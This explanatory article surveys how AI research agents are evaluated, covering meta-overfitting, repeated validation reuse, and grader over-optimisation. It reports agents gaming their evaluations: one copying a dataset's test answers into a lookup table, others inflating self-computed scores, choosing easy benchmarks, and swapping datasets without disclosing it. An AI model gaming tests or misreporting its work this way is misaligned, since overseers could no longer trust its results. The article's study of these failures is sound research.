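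The experts' rankings had a correlation of only 0.19 with the judge's and 0.30 with each other's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Both figures may be lower than they would be for typical tasks, because the team picked these tasks for disagreement. All ten tasks came from the machine-learning papers, so the study does not show how well the judge grades science.

A second study covered 29 tasks, 11 of them from the science papers, and included only cases in which the judge scored Faraday at least 0.2 above both Claude and Codex. Eleven experts made 41 blind rankings of one attempt by each system. They put Faraday first in 71% of the rankings, about twice the rate expected by chance, and disagreed with the judge in the other 29%. Falck and colleagues state that the result does not show whether experts prefer Faraday on average.

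The team chose tasks that someone with a general machine-learning background could assess. This choice is reasonable if the science papers are mostly machine learning, but a specialist in proteins or weather might notice different mistakes. Researchers who wrote four of the original papers also commented on Faraday's attempts. They praised some clever choices and close attention to the original equations, but criticised needlessly complicated code and a test problem that was "probably too easy".

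### When the paper supplies the method

Replication is limited because the paper tells the agent what kind of study to do, and adding more fields would not fix that. Faraday needs real research skills to fill in missing details and shrink the experiment sensibly, but it never has to decide whether the question calls for an experiment, a simulation or an observational study. Inherent, the start-up that built Faraday, wants its platform to go further and find out which questions are worth asking, according to The Next Web's *Ex-DeepMind researchers raised $50M to build AI* (2026). Falck and colleagues describe replication as a first step towards original research.

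A modified version of Replica could test how well an agent chooses a method. The evaluator would take observational studies with public data and black out the methods section as well as the results, leaving the agent with only the question and the data. Faraday and the untrained Qwen model would both attempt the studies with the same coding tool, and epidemiologists would grade the designs without knowing which agent produced them. If Faraday's designs were no better than Qwen's, its training on machine-learning experiments would not have improved its choice of method for these studies, even if it replicates papers about proteins and the weather well.

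## Whether the methods a system invents work on new problems

A method that a research system invents, such as the loss function described earlier, needs a separate test from the system itself.

Goldie and colleagues describe the work of inventing such methods as a set of nested loops. One of the simpler subjects in DiscoGen, their generator of research tasks, is forecasting greenhouse gases:

- In the inner loop, a forecasting model learns from readings of one gas from before 2014. Readings from 2015–2025 then test the model.
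- In the middle loop, the research system changes the forecasting method, reruns the inner loop and keeps whatever helps. It works on methane and sulphur hexafluoride, the meta-train datasets. Carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide, the meta-test datasets, then test the method.
- In the outer loop, an engineer or another AI system improves the research system itself, by changing its instructions or its weights, so that it invents better methods across many tasks. Tasks from another subject, such as predicting the paths of vehicles, then test the research system.

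Each loop needs its own unseen data, because an outer loop may make choices using the test data of the loop inside it. Suppose an engineer tries 30 sets of instructions for a research system and keeps the one that leads to the best forecasts of carbon dioxide. The system still hasn't seen the carbon dioxide readings, but the engineer has used them to choose the instructions, so the readings can't also show how well those instructions work on new problems.

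### Nineteen held-out integrals

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (*Nature*, 2026) includes a very small test of the middle loop. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues at Google had their system improve a standard Python routine for calculating integrals. They collected 38 integrals that the routine gets wrong and whose answers are known, and randomly split them into 19 for development and 19 for testing.

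The system searched through 1,000 versions of the code, scoring each on the development integrals. The best version splits an infinite range into finite pieces and estimates the total from the first few, using a known technique for slowly converging sums. It calculated 17 of the 19 test integrals to within 3%.

The original routine had failed on all 19 test integrals, so the improvement carries over to similar integrals. With only 19 tests, the true success rate could be from about 67% to 99%. All 38 integrals came from one reference book and involve functions that oscillate out to infinity, so the test doesn't cover other kinds of difficult integral.

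### How DiscoGen builds a task

A DiscoGen task specifies a subject, the parts of the code that the agent may rewrite, and the datasets for meta-train and meta-test. It also sets a goal (a better score, less energy or less time) and decides whether the agent starts from working code or an empty template. Each subject allows a large number of combinations:

number of tasks = 6b × (2ᵐ − 1) × (3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1)

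Here m is the number of parts the agent might rewrite, d is the number of datasets, b is the number of versions of the underlying code, and the 6 is three goals times two starting points. The last bracket counts the ways to assign each dataset to meta-train, meta-test or neither, with at least one in meta-train and one in meta-test. Greenhouse gas forecasting has two rewritable parts, four datasets and one version of the code, which gives 6 × 3 × 50 = 900 tasks.

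The 14 subjects together allow about 99 billion tasks, but 98% of these come from a single subject, multi-agent reinforcement learning, and all of them recombine fewer than 100 datasets. Two random tasks from the same subject will often share datasets and rewritable parts, so a new subject is a much stronger test of a research system than a new task in an old subject.

DiscoGen creates the meta-test part of a task only after the agent has finished its method. If the test datasets were on the machine from the start, the agent could read them or try its method on them. DiscoGen also rebuilds every file except those the agent was allowed to rewrite, which discards any changes to the scoring code.

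Switching to new data also exposes code that only fits the development (meta-train) datasets. For example, an image classifier with a fixed number of categories may crash on a dataset that has more. Goldie and colleagues found that most failed runs came from syntax errors or code too specific to the meta-train data.

### Signs of overfitting to the development datasets

DiscoBench is a fixed set of DiscoGen tasks for comparing agents. Goldie and colleagues used it to test agents built on three open models from 2025, along with the standard human-designed algorithm for each task. They rated the competitors using Elo, the system used in chess, in which a better score on a dataset counts as a win. A lead of D points translates into an expected win rate:

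expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In one analysis, the agents were rerun until each had three working methods per task, so that crashes would not affect the ratings. On the meta-train datasets, the standard algorithms were rated 1080 and the best agent, which used DeepSeek-V3.2, was rated 1049. On the meta-test datasets, the ratings were 1153 and 998. The standard algorithms' lead therefore grew from 31 points to 155, which raises their expected win rate against this agent from 54% to 71%.

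We would expect this if the agent had fitted its methods too closely to the development datasets, which Goldie and colleagues call meta-overfitting. Another possible explanation is that the meta-test datasets are less new to the standard algorithms than to the agent's methods, because human researchers have developed standard algorithms on well-known public datasets for years, perhaps including some of the meta-test ones.

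Goldie and colleagues also found that the methods with the highest meta-train scores generally did not transfer well. Neither of the two methods they singled out for transferring well had the top meta-train score, so choosing the top scorer would have missed both. One of the two was a formula for training language models that borrows a technique from face recognition.

### Tuning the instructions on more tasks

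Goldie and colleagues also ran the outer loop, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the DeepSeek agent's instructions 30 times, using the scores of the agent's earlier methods on both meta-train and meta-test datasets. One version of the experiment used the same task for all 30 rewrites, and the others used 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. The tuning left out four of the 14 subjects.

| Tasks used for tuning | Meta-test rating in the ten tuning subjects | Meta-test rating in the four held-out subjects |
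|---|---|---|
| 1 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 991 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1067 | 1024 |

Going from one task to 30 raised the rating by 41 points in the held-out subjects. That is an expected win rate of about 56%, compared with 50% for equal agents. In the subjects used for tuning, the gain was 102 points, or a win rate of about 64%.

The ratings rise steadily in both columns, but the evidence for the held-out subjects is weak. The 95% intervals for one task (954 to 1011) and 30 tasks (995 to 1052) overlap, and the 41-point difference is about as large as chance could plausibly produce. The intervals also don't account for luck in the tuning itself. The single task involved simple video games, and most of the resulting instructions were about one of them, Breakout. A different task might have led to better instructions.

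Part of the gain may also come from more reliable code rather than better algorithms. Failed runs lower the ratings, and the success rate in the held-out subjects rose from 65% to 72%.

This experiment changed only the model's instructions, not its weights. The instructions tuned on 30 tasks are mostly broad advice about machine learning, which we expect to apply in other subjects. Reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks could teach a model far more than a page of advice can, but could also teach it more habits that suit only those tasks.

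The experiment's result is a strong reason to use meta-test datasets, because an evaluator with only meta-train scores would have chosen the wrong instructions. In the held-out subjects, the instructions tuned on 10 tasks had the highest meta-train rating, 1031, compared with 1005 for those tuned on 30.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Two Anthropic studies from 2026 tested whether methods invented by AI agents work on new problems and new models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak teacher represents people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

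The agents developed their methods on a dataset of paired chatbot answers, in which a model has to predict which answer people prefer. The teacher was a model with half a billion parameters, whose labels contained many mistakes. The student had 4 billion parameters and learned without seeing the correct labels. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

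Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% if it trained on correct labels. A method that gets the student to 75% without those labels has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the gap. If the student scores no better than its teacher, the method has recovered none of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, and the best of these recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of it within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The 97% is best treated as a development score, because the agents could check their results on the test set an unlimited number of times.

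### Maths, code and a production model

The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to judging answers in mathematics and programming. They could adjust settings for the new subjects, but could not add or remove parts of a method. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at programming.

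Even the 47% was about double the result of the best human-tuned method, so the system's best method clearly did more than fit the chat data. Its second-best method relied heavily on the guesses the strong model made before any training, and Wen and colleagues found that those guesses were much worse for code than for mathematics.

In both new subjects the task was still to judge answers, so the transfer was easier than it may sound. But the researchers had a good reason not to develop methods in those subjects, because agents that worked directly on mathematics found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and that they could ignore the teacher. Methods that used such shortcuts even passed tests on different or harder problems, because the same patterns appeared there. Agents that worked on chat data had no chance to find these shortcuts, so the success of their methods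 in mathematics is more convincing evidence that the methods generalise.

The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' "most effective method", but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap on the chat data. The method behind the 97% result therefore seems not to have been tested on the production system.

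The method Wen and colleagues tested combines the teacher's labels with the strong model's own initial preferences, and estimates which labels are probably wrong. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that letting the model reason before it answered could have drawn out stronger preferences. This was one attempt with one method, so it's weak evidence that the agents' methods fail on large models in general. But it shows how a method can depend on a feature of the original problem that is missing from the next one.

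### Ten unwanted behaviours

In the August study, agents tried to reduce ten unwanted behaviours in small open models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report the work in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. When they revised the paper, they dropped "reliably" from its original title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

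For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a way to train the model, describe it in writing before seeing any results, and train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

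share of improvement = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which favours methods that work on every benchmark. For example, a method that achieves 81% on one benchmark and 25% on another scores 45% (√(0.81 × 0.25)), while the ordinary average would be 53%. A method that achieves nothing on one benchmark scores zero overall.

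Chen and colleagues report that the best methods' scores ranged from 26% for giving in to users' beliefs to 96% for exploiting flawed measures of success. These are development scores, like the 97% in April. The team tested transfer on a benchmark the agents had never seen, where the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours.

The withheld benchmarks differed in how unfamiliar they were. The hidden-instructions test put the model in a new setting where it could use tools. The power-seeking test used other games from a benchmark the agents had already been working with.

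The team also ran automated audits, in which another model invents a scenario, talks to the model being tested for up to five turns and scores its worst behaviour. The agents' methods made the models safer for almost every behaviour and conversation length. Nobody had used these audits to choose the methods, so they are a cleaner test than the withheld benchmarks, which the team had used to choose among the leading candidates.

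The same methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In four of the ten cases, the larger model came from a different family, which makes the result more impressive. But the largest model had only 14 billion parameters, and the team tested only whether the methods still outperformed an untrained model.

The chosen methods probably also weakened general abilities. The team rejected methods that clearly damaged these abilities, but only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points counted as clear damage. Chen and colleagues report that scores for following detailed instructions fell for all ten chosen methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each fall is within the margin of error, but falls in all ten are hard to explain by chance.

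### What could explain the better transfer

The two studies differ in many ways:

| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Model running the agents | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Problem | Learning from a weaker teacher | Ten unwanted behaviours |
| Material for development | One chat task | Three to five benchmarks per behaviour |
| What agents submitted | Predictions for the test examples | A trained model |
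| New models | Claude Sonnet 4 | Open models up to 4.7 times larger |

Of the changes, developing on several benchmarks has the best evidence behind it. Wen and colleagues had recommended it after the April study, and Chen and colleagues tested how much it mattered by removing the extra benchmarks. A team of agents that worked on only one benchmark for hidden instructions achieved 71% of the possible improvement on it. On two other benchmarks for the same behaviour, the team's best method achieved 2% and −12%, where the negative result means it made the model worse.

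They repeated this with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to help with harmful requests. Three teams of eight agents worked on a different benchmark per team. Each team made progress on its own benchmark, but the teams' best methods had an average effect close to zero on the others.

These teams used the newer setup, and their methods still didn't transfer. A better agent and stricter rules therefore don't seem to be enough when there is only one benchmark. If scores are combined across several benchmarks with a geometric mean, a method that exploits a quirk of one benchmark gets little or no credit.

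Other changes may have helped too. In August, the agents submitted a trained model and never saw the test examples, so they couldn't adapt their predictions to patterns in them. Most of their methods also build training data from the model's own answers, so they can produce new data when applied to a different model. Chen and colleagues did not test either effect separately.

The August methods also faced an easier standard, because on the withheld benchmarks and in the audits they only had to improve on a model without the new training. In April, the comparisons in mathematics and code included the best human-tuned methods, and the production test used a far more capable model. The August study did compare agents with 28 human researchers, and the agents' best methods won for all seven behaviours the humans worked on. But this comparison used the development benchmarks, and the humans could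 not revise their ideas after seeing results, so it doesn't show that the agents' methods transfer better than human ones.

A fairer comparison would give the April problem to two groups of Claude Opus 4.8 agents, each with the same total budget. One group would develop methods on chat data alone and the other on both chat and mathematics, and then both would take the code test. If the second group did much better, the extra subject would be the likely reason.

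Higher development scores also don't always lead to better transfer. For each of two behaviours, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different points in the ranking. On deception, where a lower score is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. On hidden instructions, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The mid-ranked methods gave nearly all the benefit, although eight methods are too few to show a general pattern.

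Developing a method directly on a larger model avoids the problem of transferring it there. In another experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours, they had raised its alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. However, the final score was based on the same audits that had guided the agents, so the experiment had no unseen test.

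## Repeated tuning against the same validation data

To compare its attempts at developing a method, a research system usually trains each model on one set of data and scores it on a validation set of other examples from the same source. The first score is a fair estimate of how that model would do on new examples. But the system uses each score to decide what to try next, and after several hundred rounds it keeps whatever scored best. By then the validation data has influenced the result, even if no model trained on it.

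Part of the problem is luck. Suppose a system tries 1,000 models that are all right 80% of the time, and scores them on 10,000 examples. If the models make unrelated mistakes, the highest score will be about 81.3%, and the system will report an improvement even though the models are equally accurate.

### From 2 points to 19

If the system fixes all its candidates in advance, there is a simple limit on how misleading their scores can be:

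largest error = √(ln(2K / δ) / (2n))

Here K is the number of candidates, n is the number of validation examples and δ is the chance that the limit fails. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the reasoning behind the formula. For one candidate, the chance of an error larger than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n), by Hoeffding's inequality. For K candidates, the chance that at least one has such an error is at most K times that bound, or 2Ke^(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

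With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit on the largest error is about 2.3 percentage points. The number of candidates matters little, since a million would raise the limit only to 3.0 points.

However, a research system writes its 500th model after seeing the results of the first 499, so its candidates aren't fixed in advance and the validation data helps determine them. The formula still works if K counts every final model the system could have ended up with, but that number can be enormous. Suppose the system learns only whether each attempt beat the previous best. After 1,000 attempts, there are 2^1000 possible sequences of yes-or-no answers, and each could lead to a different final model. With K = 2^1000, the guarantee weakens from 2.3 points to about 19. If the system sees exact scores instead, the guarantee weakens to about 68 points, which is useless.

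The real error can be large when the guarantee is weak, though it need not be. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Because the labels were random, no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier that scored over 63% on the held-out data.

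The analyst used the held-out data to check 10,000 attributes and one final classifier. If all 10,001 candidates had been fixed in advance, the formula's error bound would be about 2.5 points, but the actual error was 13 points. Each check revealed only a small chance pattern in the held-out data, but the final classifier combined 500 of them.

### Fresh data, less feedback, or one last test

The standard remedy is to use fresh data whenever the next step depends on earlier results. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, point out that this requires a lot of data. Splitting 10,000 validation examples among 1,000 attempts leaves ten for each, far too few to compare two decent models.

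Their alternative is to reuse the data but add random noise to every answer. The idea comes from differential privacy, a way of releasing statistics so that changing any one person's record barely affects them. An analyst who sees only the noisy answers can learn about the population but very little about the quirks of a particular sample. The data required then grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so 100 times as many questions need about ten times as much data.

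The 2015 paper adds a method called Thresholdout, which also limits how often the analyst learns anything:

1. It compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data.
2. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data.
3. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
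4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. But it may suit research agents poorly, because large neural networks often fit their training data almost perfectly. Their training and validation scores would then differ on nearly every attempt, which would quickly use up Thresholdout's budget.

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions. It releases a new score only when a submission beats the same competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. This prevents competitors from exploiting small fluctuations, but according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), keeping the error to one percentage point takes about a million validation examples. The method also fails if one competitor can open a new account for every submission. A team of agents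 that share notes could cause the same problem if each had its own Ladder.

The remaining remedy is a final test that the system uses only once. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, scores submissions on one part of the test data during the contest and on another part at the end. DiscoGen's meta-test datasets and Scientist World's hidden metrics serve a similar purpose. Provided nobody revises the method afterwards, a final test reveals overfitting that occurred during the search, although it doesn't prevent it.

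Kaggle's final scores give mixed evidence of how common the problem is. The 2014 paper reports that they frequently reveal significant overfitting, but Blum and Hardt found little in the competition they analysed. A later review of more than 100 competitions also found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The worst case is therefore possible, but ordinary machine-learning work seems to fall well short of it.

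### A strategy in 32 tokens

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) propose a reason in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. Research agents see hundreds of scores, but their final strategy is usually a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a learning rate. There are far fewer short descriptions than possible sequences of scores, so if a short description is enough to specify the final model, K in the formula is much smaller than it looks.

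They tested this with three agents, all running on Claude Opus. An explorer made up to several hundred attempts to improve a model and saw the model's score on the validation data after each one. Each time the explorer set a new record, a compressor read its notes and code and described the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). A reproducer then received the description and the training data, but not the validation data or the explorer's code. Anything the explorer had learned from the validation data could reach the reproducer only through that description.

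The experiment covered eight datasets, from census data and photographs to language modelling. With 32 tokens, the reproducer beat the explorer's validation score or came within 5% of it for 38 of 41 records. On the language-modelling task, the explorer had made about 30 non-standard choices. Performance held up after compression to 16 tokens but dropped sharply at 8.

The 5% criterion is too lenient for some of these datasets. On movie-review sentiment, a reproducer with a blank description was right 91.1% of the time, while the explorers' best models reached about 94%. A blank description would therefore have passed, as it would on the census data. These two datasets account for 8 of the 38 successes. The test is more demanding on the synthetic gene-expression data, where a reproducer with a blank description reached 62% and the best models reached about 75%.

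The formal guarantee is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 10,000 validation examples, the limit for a 32-token description is still about 14 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is loose, because it counts every possible string of tokens, nearly all of which are gibberish. The guarantee also applies to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

A second experiment gives a guarantee for the explorer's own model. The explorer learned only whether each attempt had set a new record, and it did at least as well on all eight datasets as explorers that saw exact scores. For the guarantee, Bertran and colleagues fixed limits of 50 attempts and seven records in advance. The first attempt always counts as a record, so there are about 14 million ways to place seven records among 50 attempts, compared with about 10^15 sequences of 50 unrestricted yes-or-no answers.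 With 5,000 validation examples, the basic formula then gives a limit of 4.7 points at the seventh record. A sharper version for classification accuracy gives between 0.6 and 2.5 points, depending on the dataset and the record.

On the five classification datasets, the actual gaps between the validation score and the score on a third, untouched set ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points. In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no answers, the same counting improves the guarantee from 19 points to about 7 if the system must stop after 20 records.

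Bertran and colleagues also tried to make their explanation fail. They gave explorers direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. For several datasets, they also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. The explorers soon began training on the validation data. At 38 of 102 records, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on the untouched set. A reproducer with a 128-token description scored more than 5% below the explorer in all 38 of these cases, but in only 6 of the other 64, so failure to reproduce was a good sign of overfitting. Because the cheating was blatant, the experiment doesn't show whether the check would catch milder cases.

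### When agents score their own work

Results on MLE-bench, which tests agents on past Kaggle competitions, seem to differ. Earlier work had found that agents would win medals in 9 to 13 percentage points more of their attempts if they chose their final submission by test score instead of validation score. Longer searches could even make the results worse. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) investigates why.

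They describe several possible causes. Agents often calculated and reported their own validation scores, which let them inflate the results. They also split the data differently from one attempt to the next, so a worse model could win because its split was easier. Some scores were wrong. In one competition, an agent's code stored the correct answers as words but set the scoring function to use numbers, so the function returned a perfect score for any predictions. If a search had relied on this score, no later model could have beaten it, and the search would have stopped making progress.

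The researchers call their remedy Hidden Consistent Evaluation. Before the search begins, they split the labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% for scoring attempts and 10% for choosing the final submission. The agent never sees the labels in the last two parts. A separate program runs each solution and returns only its score on the data for scoring attempts.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their agent on 30 competitions with and without this protocol. They measured its average percentile among the human competitors, where 100 is first place.

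| | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| With Hidden Consistent Evaluation | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without it | 56.8 | 56.3 |

These figures imply gains of 15.0 and 19.7 points, although the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4. The effect is large either way, and the agent achieved it with 20% less training data. Without the protocol, two more days of searching brought no improvement.

They then compared two ways of choosing the final submission, by its score on the search data or by its score on the final 10%. If the agent had overfitted to the search data, the first method should have done clearly worse, and the gap should have grown as the search went on. The difference was marginal, and test performance kept improving with both methods. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that inconsistent scoring caused most of the earlier decline, but add that true overfitting could still become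 a problem when agents have more computing power.

The evidence for that conclusion is good, but the protocol fixed the split, hid the labels and took scoring away from the agent all at once. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much each change contributed.

### Why the two studies agree

The two studies' findings are consistent, because the explorers in Bertran and colleagues' main experiments already worked under similar rules. The validation data was fixed, the explorers couldn't access it, and separate code calculated the scores. Under those conditions, both studies found little overfitting after long searches. The large gaps appeared when agents could train on the validation data, as in the stress test, or when they controlled the scoring, as in the earlier MLE-bench experiments.

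A fixed split makes comparisons fairer, even though the system reuses it. Suppose one model is right 81% of the time and another 80%, and each is scored on 1,000 examples. If the two models are scored on different examples, the worse one will come out ahead more than a quarter of the time. If they are scored on the same examples and disagree on only 5% of them, this will happen less than 10% of the time, because an unusually easy set helps both models equally. A search that makes hundreds of such comparisons will therefore choose the worse model far less often with a fixed split.

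The results may not extend to small validation sets, because every classification dataset in Bertran and colleagues' main experiments had at least 5,000 validation examples. With only 200 examples, validation scores could be off by up to 16 points, even for 1,000 candidates fixed in advance.

### Choosing results by their test scores

A final test protects against overfitting only if the system doesn't use it to make choices. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) checked whether Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that write whole papers, meet this condition. They also looked for three other bad practices. To rule out recall, they invented a task in which a model must work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes.

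To test for the misuse of test data, Luo and colleagues took five finished experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them by training and validation scores. At first the test scores followed the same order. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best validation score had the worst test score, and reran each system's selection step. They ran 200 trials per condition.

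| Experiment chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2: best on validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst on validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |
| Agent Laboratory: best on validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst on validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |

Reversing the test scores made a difference for both systems, so both clearly used them, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them heavily. The test scores they report are therefore really validation scores. Choosing once among five candidates does little harm when the test set has 10,000 examples, because the formula limits the error to 1.6 points. But both systems can build further experiments on the candidate they choose, so the test data can influence many successive rounds.

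Luo and colleagues tested whether each system would choose favourable benchmarks by asking it to select four of 20 datasets of varying difficulty. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest fifth of the datasets, compared with 18.0% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list, whatever their difficulty.

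To detect data leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A model that learned the true rule could then score only about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that the system had seen the test labels. They found no sign of leakage in 20 runs of each system. But The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% or more in four runs because it had replaced the dataset with a smaller or artificial one. Its papers sometimes did not mention such changes.

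The test for metric misuse offered two equally reasonable measures and corrupted the test data so that results looked worse on one of them. Neither system consistently picked the measure that made results look better. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first, and The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 40% of runs.

These failures are hard to see in a finished paper. When a language model checked papers for the four problems, it was right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, but it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. Luo and colleagues had inserted some of the problems by hand, so accuracy on naturally occurring ones could differ. They tested only two systems, both from 2025, and newer ones may behave better.

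### Overfitting in one run and failing on new tasks

Overfitting within a run means that the chosen model does worse on new examples of the same problem. The small gaps that Bertran and colleagues found come from splitting data from a single source, so they don't show how an agent would do on a different problem, such as planning a study of hospital records. Conversely, a capable agent could score badly on MLE-bench because of a bug in the benchmark's scoring code.

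The formula also applies when developers repeatedly tune an agent on one benchmark, but n is then the number of tasks, however many examples each task contains. For a benchmark of 30 competitions, the limit on the error is about 25 points for one agent fixed in advance and about 34 for the best of 30 versions. Real errors are probably much smaller, but a team that tunes its agent on a few dozen tasks has little protection against overestimating how well it performs.

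Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2 on new tasks by running it with the same configuration on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent research papers. It beat the best published result on 11 of them, but when they inspected the code, only six of those results were clean. On a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, copied the test answers into a lookup table and scored 100%. Hiding the validation labels does not stop an agent from finding answers on the internet.

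The six clean successes mostly came from well-known techniques, such as averaging the predictions of several models. This fits Bertran and colleagues' explanation but also suggests a limit to it. A 32-token description works because the reproducer already knows what its terms mean. A really new method would have no familiar name, so it would take longer to describe, and the argument against overfitting would be weaker. Repeating the compression experiment on problems that standard techniques can't solve would show whether agents still overfit so little when they have to invent something.

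## When training and testing use the same grader

An evaluator can test a system on held-out tasks, fields and dates and still learn little about generalisation if the grader is the one used in training. Suppose a model judge gives extra credit to any plan that states exact numbers, such as a sample size or a learning rate, whether or not the numbers make sense. A planner trained against this judge on machine-learning goals will learn to add numbers. Its scores will rise on unseen goals in machine learning, medicine and physics, because the judge has the same weakness in every field. The generalisation gap will be close to zero, even if the plans are no better.

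This is reward over-optimisation, a rise in the training grader's score that independent graders do not confirm. Any grader's score is partly the real quality of a plan and partly the grader's error, and reinforcement learning favours whatever raises the total. If quality and error vary independently and roughly follow bell curves, then:

real share of the gain = V_q / (V_q + V_e)

V_q is the variance in quality among the model's plans, and V_e is the variance in the grader's error. Early in training, some plans are much better than others. If V_q is 4 and V_e is 1, 80% of the gain is real. Once nearly all the plans are decent, V_q might fall to 0.5. If V_e is still 1, only a third of any further gain is real.

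The grader's random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of attempts, so the model learns to exploit the errors that recur from task to task. These errors also raise its scores on new tasks marked by the same grader.

### How ResearchPlanGen trains a planner

Goel and colleagues built ResearchPlanGen, the collection of research goals described earlier, and trained planners on it in four steps:

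1. Llama-4-Maverick, an open model, reads a paper and picks out up to three insights. For each one it writes a research goal, 15 rubric items and a reference solution that summarises what the paper did.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet cuts each rubric to ten items and scores the candidates, and the best one from each paper goes into the collection.
3. The planner, Qwen3-30B, writes eight plans for the goal.
4. A frozen copy of the same model, as it was before training, grades the plans. It has the rubric and the reference solution, which the planner never sees.

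A model can usefully grade its own plans in this way because checking a plan against a list is easier than writing one. The reward is:

reward = (rubric items satisfied / all rubric items) − format penalty

The penalty is 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or lacks the required markers, and 0 otherwise. Goel and colleagues added the word limit because plans grew much longer in early experiments. A longer plan is likely to cover more of the rubric, and model judges tend to favour length anyway. The grader was also too lenient until they told it to list a plan's weaknesses first.

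They trained three separate planners. One used 6,872 goals from machine-learning conference papers, another used 6,573 goals from arXiv preprints in eight quantitative subjects, and the third used goals from medical papers. For the tests, they replaced the training grader with a jury of GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. These are the average percentages of rubric items that the jury marked as satisfied:

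| Planner | Machine-learning goals | arXiv goals | Medical goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.6 | 27.3 | 39.6 |
| Trained on machine learning | 31.4 | 31.2 | 41.2 |
| Trained on arXiv | – | 30.6 | 40.9 |
| Trained on medicine | 29.8 | 32.1 | 45.0 |

(The published scores of the arXiv planner on machine-learning goals are identical to its scores on arXiv goals for all three judges. This looks like a copying error, so the table leaves them out.)

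Goel and colleagues report that training a planner on medical goals raised its scores by 15% in relative terms on machine-learning goals and by 17.5% on arXiv goals, where it beat the planner trained on arXiv. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. Training on machine-learning goals added only 1.6 points on medical goals, about 30% of the 5.4 points that medical training added.

### Planning skill or a taste for detail

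Goel and colleagues think the planners learned what makes a research plan good in general. Checking for confounders and justifying each choice would help in almost any subject, and the results by subject fit this explanation. Training on medicine added 7.2 points in quantitative biology, which is close to medicine, but also 6.4 in economics and 6.2 in physics.

The planners may instead have learned what this kind of grading rewards, especially detail. The jury came from different model families than the training grader but followed the same grading procedure. In every field, the same model had also written the rubrics, and the same seven general guidelines applied.

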